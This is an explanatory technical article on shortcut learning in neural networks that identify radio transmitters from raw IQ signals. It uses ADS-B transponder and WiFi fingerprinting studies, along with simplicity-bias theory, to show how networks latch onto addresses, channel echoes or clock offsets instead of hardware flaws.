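# Shortcut learning in neural networks that identify devices and people from raw signals

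## Radio fingerprints, raw signals and shortcut learning

Radio fingerprinting identifies an individual transmitter by small manufacturing flaws in its hardware. Because of these flaws, two phones from the same production line emit slightly different waves even when they send the same bits under the same protocol. A receiver that can measure the difference can in principle tell which phone is sending. In recent years many engineers have trained neural networks to do this using labelled recordings. Shortcut learning occurs when such a network gets the labels right for a reason its designers did not intend. It may recognise the room in which a transmitter stood, the receiver that recorded it, or a recurring stretch of the message. Networks that identify people from recordings of their voices or brains can go wrong in the same way. The problem is convenient to study in radio because engineers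 can write down, term by term, what goes into a received signal.

Radio fingerprinting is much older than the use of neural networks for it. Aziz, Huso and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, trace it to identifying radar emitters, from which it spread to wireless devices in general. Its most demanding form is called specific emitter identification, which Hiles and Ahmad (2025), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, describe as recognising each individual transmitter.

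Most of the current interest is in authentication. A wireless device usually identifies itself by a number in its messages, which the sender can set to anything. For example, ships broadcast their position and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions, and AIS has no way to check the identity given in a message. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* that any AIS unit or programmable radio can transmit under any vessel's number, but the sender cannot remove the distortions of its own analogue circuits. For networks that do use cryptography, fingerprinting is proposed as a supplement. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) lists continuous authentication and access control in 5G and later mobile networks among the intended uses, along with "zero trust" architectures,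 in which a device has to keep proving its identity after it joins the network.

Radio fingerprinting is usually judged by recognition accuracy under controlled conditions. Quadar, Chehri and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Radio frequency fingerprinting*, put that accuracy at 70–90% before deep learning and as high as 95–99% with it. But their survey is about generalization, meaning whether a trained network still works in conditions that differ from those in which its training data was recorded.

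### From a message to IQ samples

A digital transmitter sends data in frames. Each frame opens with a preamble, a fixed pattern that every transmitter using the protocol shares. It helps the receiver find the start of the frame and adjust to it. After the preamble, a frame typically contains an address or other identifier, the payload (the data the sender wants to deliver) and check bits.

The transmitter turns these bits into two waveforms, the in-phase waveform $I(t)$ and the quadrature waveform $Q(t)$. It then loads both onto one fast oscillation, the carrier, with frequency $f_c$:

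$$s(t) = I(t)\cos(2\pi f_c t) - Q(t)\sin(2\pi f_c t)$$

In WiFi, for example, the carrier is at around 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, while the two waveforms occupy a band only 20 MHz wide. The receiver can separate the two waveforms because the cosine and the sine are a quarter of a cycle apart. It multiplies the incoming wave by its own cosine and sine, filters out the high-frequency terms, and measures what is left at regular intervals. Each measurement gives a pair of numbers, called an IQ sample. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, $I[n] + jQ[n]$, whose length is the strength of the wave at that instant and whose angle is its phase. "Raw signal" here means these numbers before any further processing.

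In their ship study, Abdul Razak and colleagues record 48,000 samples a second, or five for each transmitted bit, and keep the middle 512 samples of every burst, about 10.7 milliseconds of signal. They also rescale each burst to the same average power so that the network cannot use signal strength as a feature. Strength depends on how far away the ship is, and it is the easiest such influence to remove.

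### What the hardware adds

An ideal transmitter would emit exactly the wave in the formula above. Real transmitters contain transistors, resistors and capacitors whose values differ slightly from their nominal values, within some tolerance, and these differences alter the wave. Each such flaw is called a hardware impairment.

The one that comes up most often is imbalance between the I and Q branches. Each branch has its own path through the circuit, so the gains of the two are never quite equal, and the two carriers are never exactly a quarter-cycle apart. If the intended signal is $s$, an imbalanced transmitter emits

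$$\mu s + \nu s^*$$

where $s^*$ is the same signal with the sign of Q reversed, $\mu$ is close to one and $\nu$ is small. The extra term is audible, so to speak, as a faint mirror image: a pure tone at one frequency brings with it a weak tone at the opposite frequency. Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018), in *ORACLE*, measured this image on a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio that a computer program controls. At several settings of the radio's correction factor, the image lay 17 to 18 decibels below the tone, or at roughly 1.5 to 2% of its power. For a simulated fleet of WiFi devices, Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020), in *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, took the distortion that the WiFi standard allows as their guide and let the gain mismatch go up to 20% and the phase mismatch up to six degrees.

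Other impairments have other signatures:

- DC offset. Some of the transmitter's own oscillator signal leaks through the mixer, the component that loads the waveforms onto the carrier. The leak adds a constant to every sample and produces a spike in the middle of the spectrum.
- Amplifier non-linearity. A perfect power amplifier would multiply its input by a constant. A real one starts to saturate when the input is strong, and engineers commonly describe it by a polynomial, $a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + \dots$, with coefficients that differ from unit to unit.
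- Phase noise. The oscillator does not keep perfect time, so the angle of the samples jitters.
- Uneven steps in the digital-to-analogue converter, where two neighbouring digital codes do not come out as far apart in voltage as they should.

These flaws interact rather than simply add up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, describe a cascade in which each component alters the signal it receives from the earlier ones. The amplifier distorts a signal that is already imbalanced, and a filter may then suppress part of that distortion. The radio fingerprint is the combined effect of the whole chain on the transmitted signal.

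Transmitter and receiver each derive the carrier from a crystal oscillator, and no two crystals run at quite the same rate. The resulting carrier frequency offset (CFO) varies between devices, so some researchers have used it as a fingerprint. Cekic and colleagues do not count it as part of the fingerprint, even though it comes from the hardware. Their reasons are that a crystal's frequency shifts by a few parts per million for every degree of temperature and also shifts with age, and that a capable adversary can set the offset to any value in software.

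### A model of the received signal

All of this fits into one line. If device $d$ sends a message, the receiver records

$$y[n] = e^{j2\pi\Delta n}\cdot (h * T_d(x))[n] + w[n]$$

with the following parts:

- $x$ is the message as the protocol prescribes it, preamble, address, payload and all.
- $T_d$ is the distortion that device $d$'s hardware applies to it.
- $h$ is the channel, meaning everything the surroundings do to the signal on its way. Radio waves bounce off walls and furniture, so several copies arrive, each with its own delay, strength and phase. The star stands for the sum of those copies: $(h*s)[n] = \sum_l h[l]\,s[n-l]$, where $h[l]$ describes the echo that arrives $l$ samples late.
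- $\Delta$ is the carrier frequency offset, in cycles per sample. The factor in front turns each sample a little further than the one before.
- $w$ is noise.

A fingerprinting network should learn only $T_d$, which is a small part of the total. A frequency offset of one part per million, less than a crystal may drift when the room warms by one degree, is 2,400 cycles a second at 2.4 GHz. Over a WiFi preamble of 320 samples, taken at 20 million samples a second, that offset turns the signal by about 14 degrees. The largest branch mismatch in the simulated fleet was six degrees. The two angles describe different kinds of distortion, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the proportions. Echoes can change the signal far more than the offset does.

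Abdul Razak and colleagues use nearly the same equation for ships, without the separate offset term. They state that fingerprinting must assume the hardware's distortion is stable for one transmitter and differs between transmitters, while the channel, the message and the noise vary from burst to burst. The assumption about variation holds for ships that move about a busy strait for days, but it fails when an engineer puts each transmitter on a shelf and records it once, because $h$ then hardly varies for any one device and differs between devices as reliably as $T_d$ does.

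The equation also leaves something out. The receiver has mixers and filters of its own, with their own flaws. Suppose the transmitter turns $x$ into $\alpha_T x + \beta_T x^*$ and the receiver does the same kind of thing to whatever comes in, with coefficients $\alpha_R$ and $\beta_R$. Ignoring channel, offset and noise, the recording is then

$$(\alpha_R\alpha_T + \beta_R\beta_T^*)\,x + (\alpha_R\beta_T + \beta_R\alpha_T^*)\,x^*$$

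*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* uses the same two coefficients in a fuller model that includes the channel and the offset. In decent hardware both $\alpha$s are close to one, so the weight of the mirror image is roughly $\beta_T + \beta_R$. The recording contains only the sum, with no indication of how much comes from the transmitter. Changing the receiver changes the mirror image of every transmitter at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the intrinsic fingerprint, which exists at the transmitter, from the observed fingerprint, which is all a receiver has to work with. Two devices with different circuits may still look alike after the channel and receiver have altered their signals.

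### Training a network on raw samples

Before deep learning, engineers chose the features by hand. They measured a device's clock speed, the spectrum of its preamble, or how far its samples fell from the ideal points that the protocol prescribes, and passed those few numbers to a simple classifier. This required knowing the protocol and deciding in advance which flaws mattered. Non-linear flaws were also hard to model. Researchers hoped that a network that takes in the raw signal would avoid these problems. In *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow (2019) sought an approach that would not depend on the protocol, and applied the same kind of network to WiFi devices and aircraft transponders. Sankhe and colleagues also claimed that their system, ORACLE, needed no channel estimate or knowledge of the protocol.

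ORACLE, though dated as a system, is a good example of how this works. The first step is to cut each recording into windows of 128 consecutive samples and lay them out as a grid of two rows, I above Q. A convolutional network then slides 50 small filters along the grid. Each filter is a list of seven numbers; at every position the network multiplies them with the seven samples underneath and adds up the products, so the output is large wherever the signal resembles the filter. A second layer of 50 filters spans both rows and can respond to relations between I and Q. Two further layers combine these outputs, and a last one produces a score $z_k$ for every transmitter $k$ in the training data. The softmax function scales the scores so that they are positive and sum to one:

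$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The filters start with arbitrary numbers. In each training step, the network receives a window with its label, and the training algorithm computes the loss $-\log p_{\text{label}}$, which is small when the correct transmitter has a high share. The algorithm then slightly changes every number in the network in the direction that reduces the loss. Sankhe and colleagues trained a network this way on more than 20 million samples from each of 16 radios of the same model, and reached 99% accuracy as long as the surroundings stayed the same. Performance fell when the surroundings changed, so for that situation the team replaced the raw signal with demodulated symbols, from which the receiver had already removed the channel's effect.

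The loss depends only on the label and the score, so any property of the window that raises the score for the correct label lowers the loss, whether or not that property comes from the hardware.

A network of this kind is a closed-set classifier, which means it assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on and has no output for "none of these". An AIS classifier trained on fifty ships will identify a signal from any other ship as one of the fifty. The softmax confidence, which is the largest softmax value, depends only on the differences between the class scores, so it is not a reliable safeguard. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and scores of −10, −13 and −14 give exactly the same shares. A signal that resembles none of the known transmitters can therefore still get a confidence of 94% if it resembles one of them somewhat more than the rest.

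### Shortcuts, confounds and domain shift

The general account of shortcut learning comes from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout almost perfectly, but its performance drops to chance when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves. Both rules fit every training picture, so the training data could not rule out the one based on position.

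At least two rules, the intended one and the shortcut, therefore pass the ordinary test. The experimenter usually shuffles the data and sets a portion aside for testing, so the test portion has the same regularities as the training portion, including the accidental ones. Geirhos and colleagues contrast this with a test on data that differ systematically from the training data, where only the intended rule still works. One of their real cases is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on images from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

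In radio, the transmitter's position in the room is also an easy shortcut. A confound is a property of the recording that goes with the label in the training data but is not the property the designers meant the network to use. In the model above, $h$ and $\Delta$ become confounds when each device has its own steady channel and offset throughout the training recordings. The message $x$ becomes one when part of it, such as an address, is unique to one sender, and the receiver becomes one if different receivers recorded different devices. Cekic and colleagues, who use the term "confounding factors", add that a network will learn whichever feature separates the devices most easily, which is rarely $T_d$.

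Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have used the position of a shape in the toy example, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. This design does not prevent a network from using the channel as a shortcut, because echoes act on every part of the signal in the same way. A filter that responds to a particular pattern of echoes therefore detects it anywhere in the frame.

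A recording session is one continuous recording of one source with an unchanged set-up. If a session is cut into thousands of windows that are shuffled into training and test sets, both sets come from the same room and receiver, at nearly the same temperature. Both the intended rule and a shortcut would therefore score highly on the test. Testing under a domain shift, a change of time, place, receiver or setting between the training data and later data, is more informative. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (Han, 2026) similarly criticizes the field's benchmarks because their accuracy figures do not show what the classifier distinguishes. If hardware model correlates with antenna position or recording session, a classifier's accuracy may come from any of these.

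A network can rely partly on a confound. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* uses the word "entangle" for networks whose internal features mix the hardware's traces with those of the surroundings and of the transmitted pattern. In such a network, either the hardware's traces or the confound can push the output towards the same device. The network may therefore keep much of its accuracy after a domain shift and still accept an outsider who reproduces only the confound, which takes far less skill than copying an amplifier's flaws. Accuracy on the enrolled devices, even on another day, cannot rule this out, so the network must also be tested on transmitters it should reject, sending the same kind of frame under similar conditions.

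## Aircraft transponders: a network that read the transmitted address

In 2019, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that their network identified 100 aircraft from raw signals with more than 99% accuracy, but largely by using the identification number that each aircraft transmits. This number is part of the message, which is the only part of a received signal that a receiver can decode exactly. The message should therefore be the easiest confound to keep out of a fingerprint, but they found that this takes more care than one might expect.

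Aircraft transponders broadcast the aircraft's identity, position and speed at 1090 MHz through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), roughly the aviation equivalent of AIS in shipping. The identity is a 24-bit number called the ICAO (International Civil Aviation Organization) address. ADS-B has no cryptographic way to verify this address, as *Zero-bias Deep Neural Network for Quickest RF Signal Surveillance* (2021) points out. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two attacks that this makes possible. Someone on the ground can replay old messages or make up new ones with a software-defined radio, and an aircraft can change the address in its own messages to pass for a trusted one. A radio fingerprint would be useful because it could reveal a false address.

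### What an ADS-B packet contains

A transponder sends each bit as a pulse half a microsecond long. A pulse in the first half of a microsecond means 1, and a pulse in the second half means 0. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues count packets in symbols of one microsecond each, and work with two types:

- A short packet has 64 symbols. The first 16, which they call the preamble, are the same for every aircraft. Symbols 17–40 hold the address. The last 24 hold parity bits, which the transponder computes from the earlier bits so that a receiver can detect errors.
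- An extended packet has 120 symbols. It starts in the same way, but 56 symbols of data, such as position or velocity, come between the address and the parity bits.

The fixed pulses take up only the first eight microseconds. *Few-Shot Specific Emitter Identification via Deep Metric Ensemble Learning* (2022) describes them as four pulses before a data block, which lasts 112 microseconds in an extended packet. The 16-symbol "preamble" must therefore include the first eight data bits, five for the packet's format and three for the transponder's capability. This hardly matters for the experiment, because two formats and eight possible capability values give at most 16 combinations, so those bits alone could identify at most 16 of the 100 aircraft.

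Researchers usually label ADS-B recordings by decoding the address in each packet. If they then give the network the whole packet, the input contains the label.

### Where the 99% came from

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used 400 packets from each aircraft for training and another 400 for testing. They cut the extended packets to 64 symbols to match the short ones, trying the first 64, the last 64, and 64 from a random starting point. They also trained networks on individual parts of the packet.

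| Input to the network | Accuracy on 100 aircraft |
|---|---|
| First 64 symbols of every packet | 99.29% |
| Short packets whole, extended packets cut at a random point or to the last 64 symbols | 65.64% and 75.49% |
| Address symbols only | about 99% |
| Preamble only | 81.66% |

Accuracy fell by 24 to 34 percentage points when the team moved the window. A network that had learned the distortion from the transmitter's hardware should have done about as well on any stretch of 64 symbols, because the hardware distorts every symbol it sends. After the move, the network did much better on short packets, which the team never had to cut and which still had their address in the usual place, than on extended packets. When the window started at the beginning of every packet, the accuracy was identical for both types.

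The shifted windows explain the difference. The last 64 symbols of an extended packet begin at symbol 57, well after the address. A window that starts at a random point contains the complete address only about three times in ten, and in varying positions. So the network did badly on packets whose address was missing or had moved.

In the test with the address alone, those 24 symbols were enough for 99% accuracy. That result alone would not prove that the network read the address, because the address symbols also carry hardware distortion, and a network doesn't necessarily use every rule that would work. Together with the effect of moving the window, it leaves little doubt that the network read the address. The address is also much easier to detect than a hardware flaw, because a changed bit moves a whole pulse, while a flaw slightly changes the pulse's shape.

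The gap between 99.29% and 81.66% is a poor measure of how much the address contributed, because the preamble is only a quarter as long as the full window and the team used smaller filters for it. The preamble figure also depends heavily on noise, and 81.66% was the best result among the six reported combinations of training and test noise.

### Two repairs that failed

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by deleting symbols 17–40, but accuracies stayed close to the original ones because the parity bits contain the same information. According to *adsb overview*, a page of documentation for decoding software, a short packet has 32 data bits followed by 24 parity bits. A companion page, *message types*, gives the rule that the parity field must equal a checksum of the 32 data bits. Those bits contain only the eight-bit header and the address.

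The checksum comes from a polynomial division. Write the header and the address as polynomials $H(u)$ and $A(u)$ whose coefficients are their bits, and do all arithmetic modulo 2. The parity bits are then the remainder

$$P(u) = \left(u^{48}H(u) + u^{24}A(u)\right) \bmod G(u)$$

where $G$ is a fixed polynomial of degree 24. Suppose two addresses $A$ and $A'$ gave the same parity bits under the same header. Then $G$ would divide $u^{24}(A - A')$. Since $G$ has a constant term, it shares no factor with $u^{24}$, so it would have to divide $A - A'$. But that polynomial has a degree below 24, so it must be zero, and the two addresses are the same.

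The parity field of a short packet is therefore a scrambled second copy of the address. A network can use it without unscrambling it, because any pattern that is fixed for each aircraft and different between aircraft works as a label. In extended packets, the parity bits also depend on the position or velocity data, so they change from message to message and are harder to exploit.

The team also tried narrowing the filters in the network's first layer to two symbols, too short to cover an address. Accuracy fell only to 97.28%, because each filter in the second layer combines several neighbouring outputs of the first. In the design the team used for preambles, a first-layer filter covers 40 samples, or two symbols, and moves one symbol at a time. A second-layer filter combines five successive outputs, so it covers $2 + 4 \times 1 = 6$ symbols.

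Narrow filters make the address harder to use but do not remove it from the input. Six symbols cover only a quarter of a 24-bit address, but the network does not need the whole address at once. The address contains 19 overlapping six-bit stretches, and the network averages the filter outputs over the packet, which gives a rough count of the patterns in it. Such a count can easily differ between 100 aircraft. Even a network limited to two symbols throughout could count how often each two-bit pattern occurs.

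### Spoofed addresses and noise

A fingerprint is supposed to provide evidence about the sender that does not depend on what the sender claims. A network that identifies aircraft by their addresses cannot do this. If an attacker transmits the address of a known aircraft, the network will tend to assign the signal to that aircraft, and so confirm the false claim. The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's hardware. (Repeated frame content also played a part in a 2025 laboratory attack on WiFi fingerprinting.)

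Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that when the network could use the address, its inflated accuracy did not depend on the noise level, as one would expect. Engineers design the bits of a message to survive noise, but hardware distortion has no such protection. With only the preamble as input, a network trained on clean signals (signal-to-noise ratio above 5 decibels) and tested on noisy ones (below 2 decibels) was 32.29% accurate. Adding artificial noise to both the training and the test signals raised this to 52.12%, still far below the accuracy with the address. Accuracy that stays near 100% as noise increases is therefore a reason to suspect that the network is decoding the message.

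### Other networks that received whole packets

That suspicion also applies to *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (Agadakos, Agadakos and colleagues, 2019). Its networks were given 64 microseconds of signal, a whole short ADS-B packet. The two networks with complex-valued weights identified 98–100% of signals from 100 aircraft at every combination of noise levels. Agadakos and colleagues concluded that these networks extract robust features despite the noise. Given the results above, it is at least as likely that the networks used the address.

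Agadakos and colleagues knew about the problem and checked for it by cutting each signal into six parts and using one part, chosen at random, in both training and testing. Their recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, still reached 98% on aircraft. The other three networks fell to between 1% and 37%. The team argued that most of the random parts contain no identifier, so the recurrent network must have learned to recognize the hardware.

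The packet layout does not support the first half of that argument. Each part lasts about 10.7 microseconds. In a short packet, the address runs through the second, third and fourth parts, and the parity bits fill the rest of the fourth and all of the fifth and sixth, so only the first part has no aircraft-specific bits. About ten bits of an address or its parity are often enough to identify one aircraft among 100.

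Still, message content cannot explain the whole 98% if about half of the packets were short, as in the collection from which the team drew its data. When the random part was the opening of a packet, the network had almost no content to use, yet it must have identified most of those packets correctly too. The other information it used may have come from the hardware, but it may also have been the carrier offset or the signal strength, since the team did not rescale the signals beforehand.

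The outside team that supplied the study's data also recorded 19 identical phones that all had the same network address and sent the same data. This is a better way to deal with the problem, because the address no longer distinguishes one phone from another. The recurrent network identified 99% of the randomly chosen parts correctly. But the team recorded the phones one after another, each in its own session, so differences between phones are confounded with differences between sessions.

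Networks trained on raw packets do not always score near-perfectly. *DeepFIR* (2020) trained a network on 1,024 consecutive unprocessed samples from each of 500 aircraft, and it got only about 50% right before the paper's method improved it. How much of the address such a slice contains depends on the sampling rate and where the slice begins, so studies that use slices need to report both.

### How later work handles message content

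To keep the network from using the transmitted address, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave it only the preamble, whose bits are the same for every transmitter and so cannot distinguish one from another. This leaves a much shorter signal and makes the method somewhat dependent on the protocol, since someone has to know where the preamble ends. The team suggested finding the preamble automatically by comparing packets from many transmitters and looking for the part they share. They left open whether a method could use the entire packet and provably ignore the identifier.

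Some later work kept the entire packet but transformed the signal before passing it to the network. *Class-Incremental Learning for Wireless Device Identification in IoT* (2021) used the first 128 microseconds of each ADS-B message, long enough to cover even an extended packet, and decoded its labels from the same message. Its network received frequency information and what the paper calls "pseudonoise" instead of the raw samples. A related approach reconstructs the ideal waveform from the decoded bits and subtracts it, leaving only distortion and noise. This weakens the trace of the message but may not erase it, because the position of the distortion still depends on the bits.

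In ship fingerprinting, researchers have mostly tried to avoid the identifier. Abdul Razak and colleagues mention one study that placed its window outside the ship's identity number and another that removed the identifier fields before training. They use the middle of each burst, which excludes the number but includes the ship's speed, position, course and heading. These fields can still help identify a ship over a short period, because it is in nearly the same place from one report to the next.

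To measure this, Abdul Razak and colleagues discarded the waveform and tried to identify 35 ships from the decoded bits alone. They identified the correct ship for 60.6% of bursts, compared with about 3% for guessing. So removing the identity number is not enough to make a message anonymous.

They then compared two burst segments of equal length, a test the ADS-B experiment lacked. One came from the middle of the burst and contained longitude, latitude and course. The other came from the end and contained mainly radio-status bits, check bits and the fading signal as the transmitter switched off. Networks trained on the middle segment identified 95.0% of bursts, against 91.9% for the end segment. At least ten days later, the team tested how well their detector separated unknown ships from enrolled ones over runs of 50 bursts. Given one ship of each kind, it ranked the unknown ship as more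 suspicious with probability 0.891 using the middle segment and 0.873 using the end segment. Message content could explain at most 0.018 of the middle segment's score, even though the bits alone reached 0.749. When enrolled ships claimed another ship's number, the end segment did slightly better than the middle one.

The end segment still carries some content. Its status bits can stay the same for minutes, and its check bits depend on the whole message, including the identity number, although they change whenever the reported position does. The recordings did not include the fixed training sequence at the start of each burst, so the team could not repeat the test on a part that is the same for every ship. Subtracting the ideal waveform lowered the probability for their full-length segment from 0.956 to 0.819. The subtraction seems to remove or obscure much of what distinguishes the transmitters,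 along with the message.

Using only the preamble avoids these difficulties, but the air and the oscillators affect the preamble as they do the rest of the packet. In experiments on WiFi preambles, Cekic and colleagues found that networks rely on the carrier frequency offset and the echoes rather than on the hardware's non-linear distortions. A year earlier, the same group had been too optimistic in concluding that a network restricted to the preamble learns those distortions (Gopalakrishnan and colleagues).

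## Clock offset and echoes: a controlled WiFi experiment

In a real building, it is hard to measure how much a network relies on the clock offset or the echoes, because nobody knows the exact echoes in a recording, and temperature, position and noise all change together. In 2020, Cekic and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own offsets and echoes to clean recordings, so they could vary the offsets and echoes while keeping everything else the same.

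The clean recordings came from an outside database and covered 19 commercial WiFi devices. Their channel was mostly flat, meaning it affected all frequencies about equally. After training on 200 preambles from each device, the network matched 99.62% of the test preambles to the correct device, compared with 5.3% expected from guessing.

### The nuisance-parameter argument

Cekic and colleagues write a recorded preamble as

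$$x = f_\theta(x_{\text{ideal}})$$

Here $x_{\text{ideal}}$ is the signal including the hardware's distortion, and $\theta$ is a nuisance parameter, a quantity that alters the signal but is of no interest in itself. In this experiment, $\theta$ is the clock offset, the set of echoes, or both.

The network learns to estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each device $y$ given the recording. Training rewards a good estimate whether it comes from $x_{\text{ideal}}$ or from $\theta$. The team defines a "day" as a period in which $\theta$ stays fixed for each device but differs between devices, so within one day $\theta$ is enough to identify the device. If $\theta$ is also easier to extract than the hardware's distortion, the network will use it and will fail on another day, when every device has a new $\theta$.

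To test this for the clock offset, the team gave each device a random offset between −40 and 40 parts per million (ppm). The range is that wide because the WiFi standard allows the transmitter's and the receiver's oscillators to be off by 20 ppm each. All packets from one device got the same offset, and the team drew new offsets for the next emulated day. The network was 94.2% accurate on its training data and 9.7% accurate on the new day.

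The test with echoes worked the same way. The team drew seven signal paths for each device from a standard statistical model of a pedestrian's surroundings, in which the longest delay is 410 nanoseconds. Accuracy was 98% on the same day and 5.8% on another, which is hardly better than guessing. The packets contained the hardware's distortion on both days, but the network barely used it.

These emulated days are somewhat harsher than real ones because the team kept each channel constant for a whole day, whereas people moving around a real room change the echoes. Still, other teams also found large drops in accuracy with field recordings made on separate days.

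### An example with two features

A small calculation shows that relying on $\theta$ is the best strategy for the training day. Suppose only two devices, A and B, transmit, equally often, and a receiver reduces each packet to two numbers, a channel feature $c$ and a hardware feature $s$. The channel feature averages +1 for A and −1 for B, and the hardware feature averages +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

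The best possible classifier compares how probable the packet is if A sent it with how probable it is if B did. The logarithm of this ratio is called the log-odds. For the channel feature it is

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid A)}{p(c \mid B)} = \frac{(c+1)^2 - (c-1)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 200c$$

The same calculation for the hardware feature gives $20s$. Because the noise in the two features is independent, their log-odds add up:

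$$L = 200c + 20s$$

The classifier chooses A if $L$ is positive and B if it is negative. At device A's average values, $L = 200 + 2 = 202$, 200 of which comes from the channel.

Suppose the two devices swap places overnight and thereby swap channels. A packet from A then has $c$ around −1 and $s$ still around 0.1, so $L$ averages −198. The noise in $L$ has a standard deviation of about 20, so the classifier would be right only if the noise raised $L$ by nearly ten standard deviations. It is almost certain to be wrong, although the hardware has not changed. A classifier that used only $s$ would have been right 84% of the time on both days.

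A swap is the worst case, but the rule also does badly when the new channel favours neither device. If $c$ averages zero for both, $L$ averages 2 for a packet from A, but the noise in $c$, multiplied by 200, gives $L$ a standard deviation of about 20. The classifier is then right about 54% of the time. The hardware feature is as informative as before, but its contribution to $L$ is much smaller than the noise from $c$, which no longer helps distinguish the devices.

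No training algorithm could have found a more accurate rule for the first day than $200c + 20s$. To get a different rule, an engineer has to change the data or remove $c$ from the input.

### Why networks favour strong and simple features

In this example the channel feature gets most of the weight because it is more reliable. Neural networks can also give a feature more weight than its reliability justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated artificial data from two features, one of which gave the right label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, but they made it more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. When the factor was large enough, networks relied more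 on the less reliable feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and networks with only linear units showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for this in a simplified model of a wide two-layer network. Let $\mu_i$ be the average size of feature $i$ relative to its noise, and $a_i$ the factor that multiplies it. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

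$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The product $a_i\mu_i$ is how far the feature shifts the input, so the network favours whichever feature shifts it further. The derivation assumes little noise and replaces part of the network's mathematics with a polynomial, so it is only a rough guide to real networks. Still, echoes and clock offsets typically shift the samples much further than hardware flaws do. Experiments in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gave a similar result. Early in training, networks learned the features that varied most across the raw data, such as the colour of handwritten digits.

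Once the network has learned the channel, the training loss does little to make it learn the hardware feature too. If $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct device, each packet changes the weights in proportion to $1 - p$. In the two-feature example, a simple linear classifier that starts with zero weights raises the channel's weight ten times as fast as the hardware's. By the time the channel contributes 10 to the log-odds, the hardware contributes only 0.1, and $1 - p$ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.00004, so each further packet barely changes the weights.

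LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that something similar happens in a two-layer network with nonlinear units. In their data, the label depends on whether two input bits are equal, so neither bit is useful alone. A third bit matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The network learns the third bit first and does so exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, it then misclassifies nearly all of them, even with enough data to learn the two-bit rule if the shortcut were absent.

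An emulated day is an extreme case of this because it contains no exceptions. When LaBonte and Muthukumar made exceptions more common in simulations, the network eventually learned the two-bit rule, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate group of units.

Shortcuts can also keep their influence for another reason. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) split a network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. The error in component $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ here is a number that depends on the data and the network. Shortcut features had large values of $\lambda_i$, so the network learned them sooner. They also had more influence on the output after training, provided that examples of the same kind varied enough.

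A feature's simplicity, as well as its size, affects whether a network uses it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 above a truck for the other. Several standard networks classified these images perfectly but used only the digit. Replacing the photograph had no effect on their output, although a network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate. In another test, networks used a simple feature with 95% predictive power and did not use complex ones that would have allowed 100%. This is common but not inevitable, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find networks that do use the photographs.

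A shortcut can also be very small. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. A standard network trained on these images classified only 15.6% of unmodified test images correctly, down from 94.0% with ordinary training. When Wu and colleagues applied the pixel changes to other images, the network classified by the pixel rather than the picture in 72% of cases.

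A clock offset is strong and simple because it rotates the signal by the same angle from each sample to the next throughout the preamble. This may explain why, with an offset for each device, accuracy on the training data was 94.2%, lower than the 99.62% on clean test data. Some devices probably had similar offsets by chance, and the network may have relied on the offset even where other features would have separated them better. The added rotation may also have made those features harder to detect.

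### Correcting the clock offset

The most direct remedy is to measure the offset and undo it, which engineers call compensation. WiFi makes this easy because parts of its preamble repeat. Suppose that the transmitted signal repeats after $L$ samples, so that $s[n+L] = s[n]$, and that the receiver records $r[n] = s[n]e^{j2\pi\theta n}$. Ignoring noise,

$$r^*[n]\,r[n+L] = |s[n]|^2 e^{j2\pi\theta L}$$

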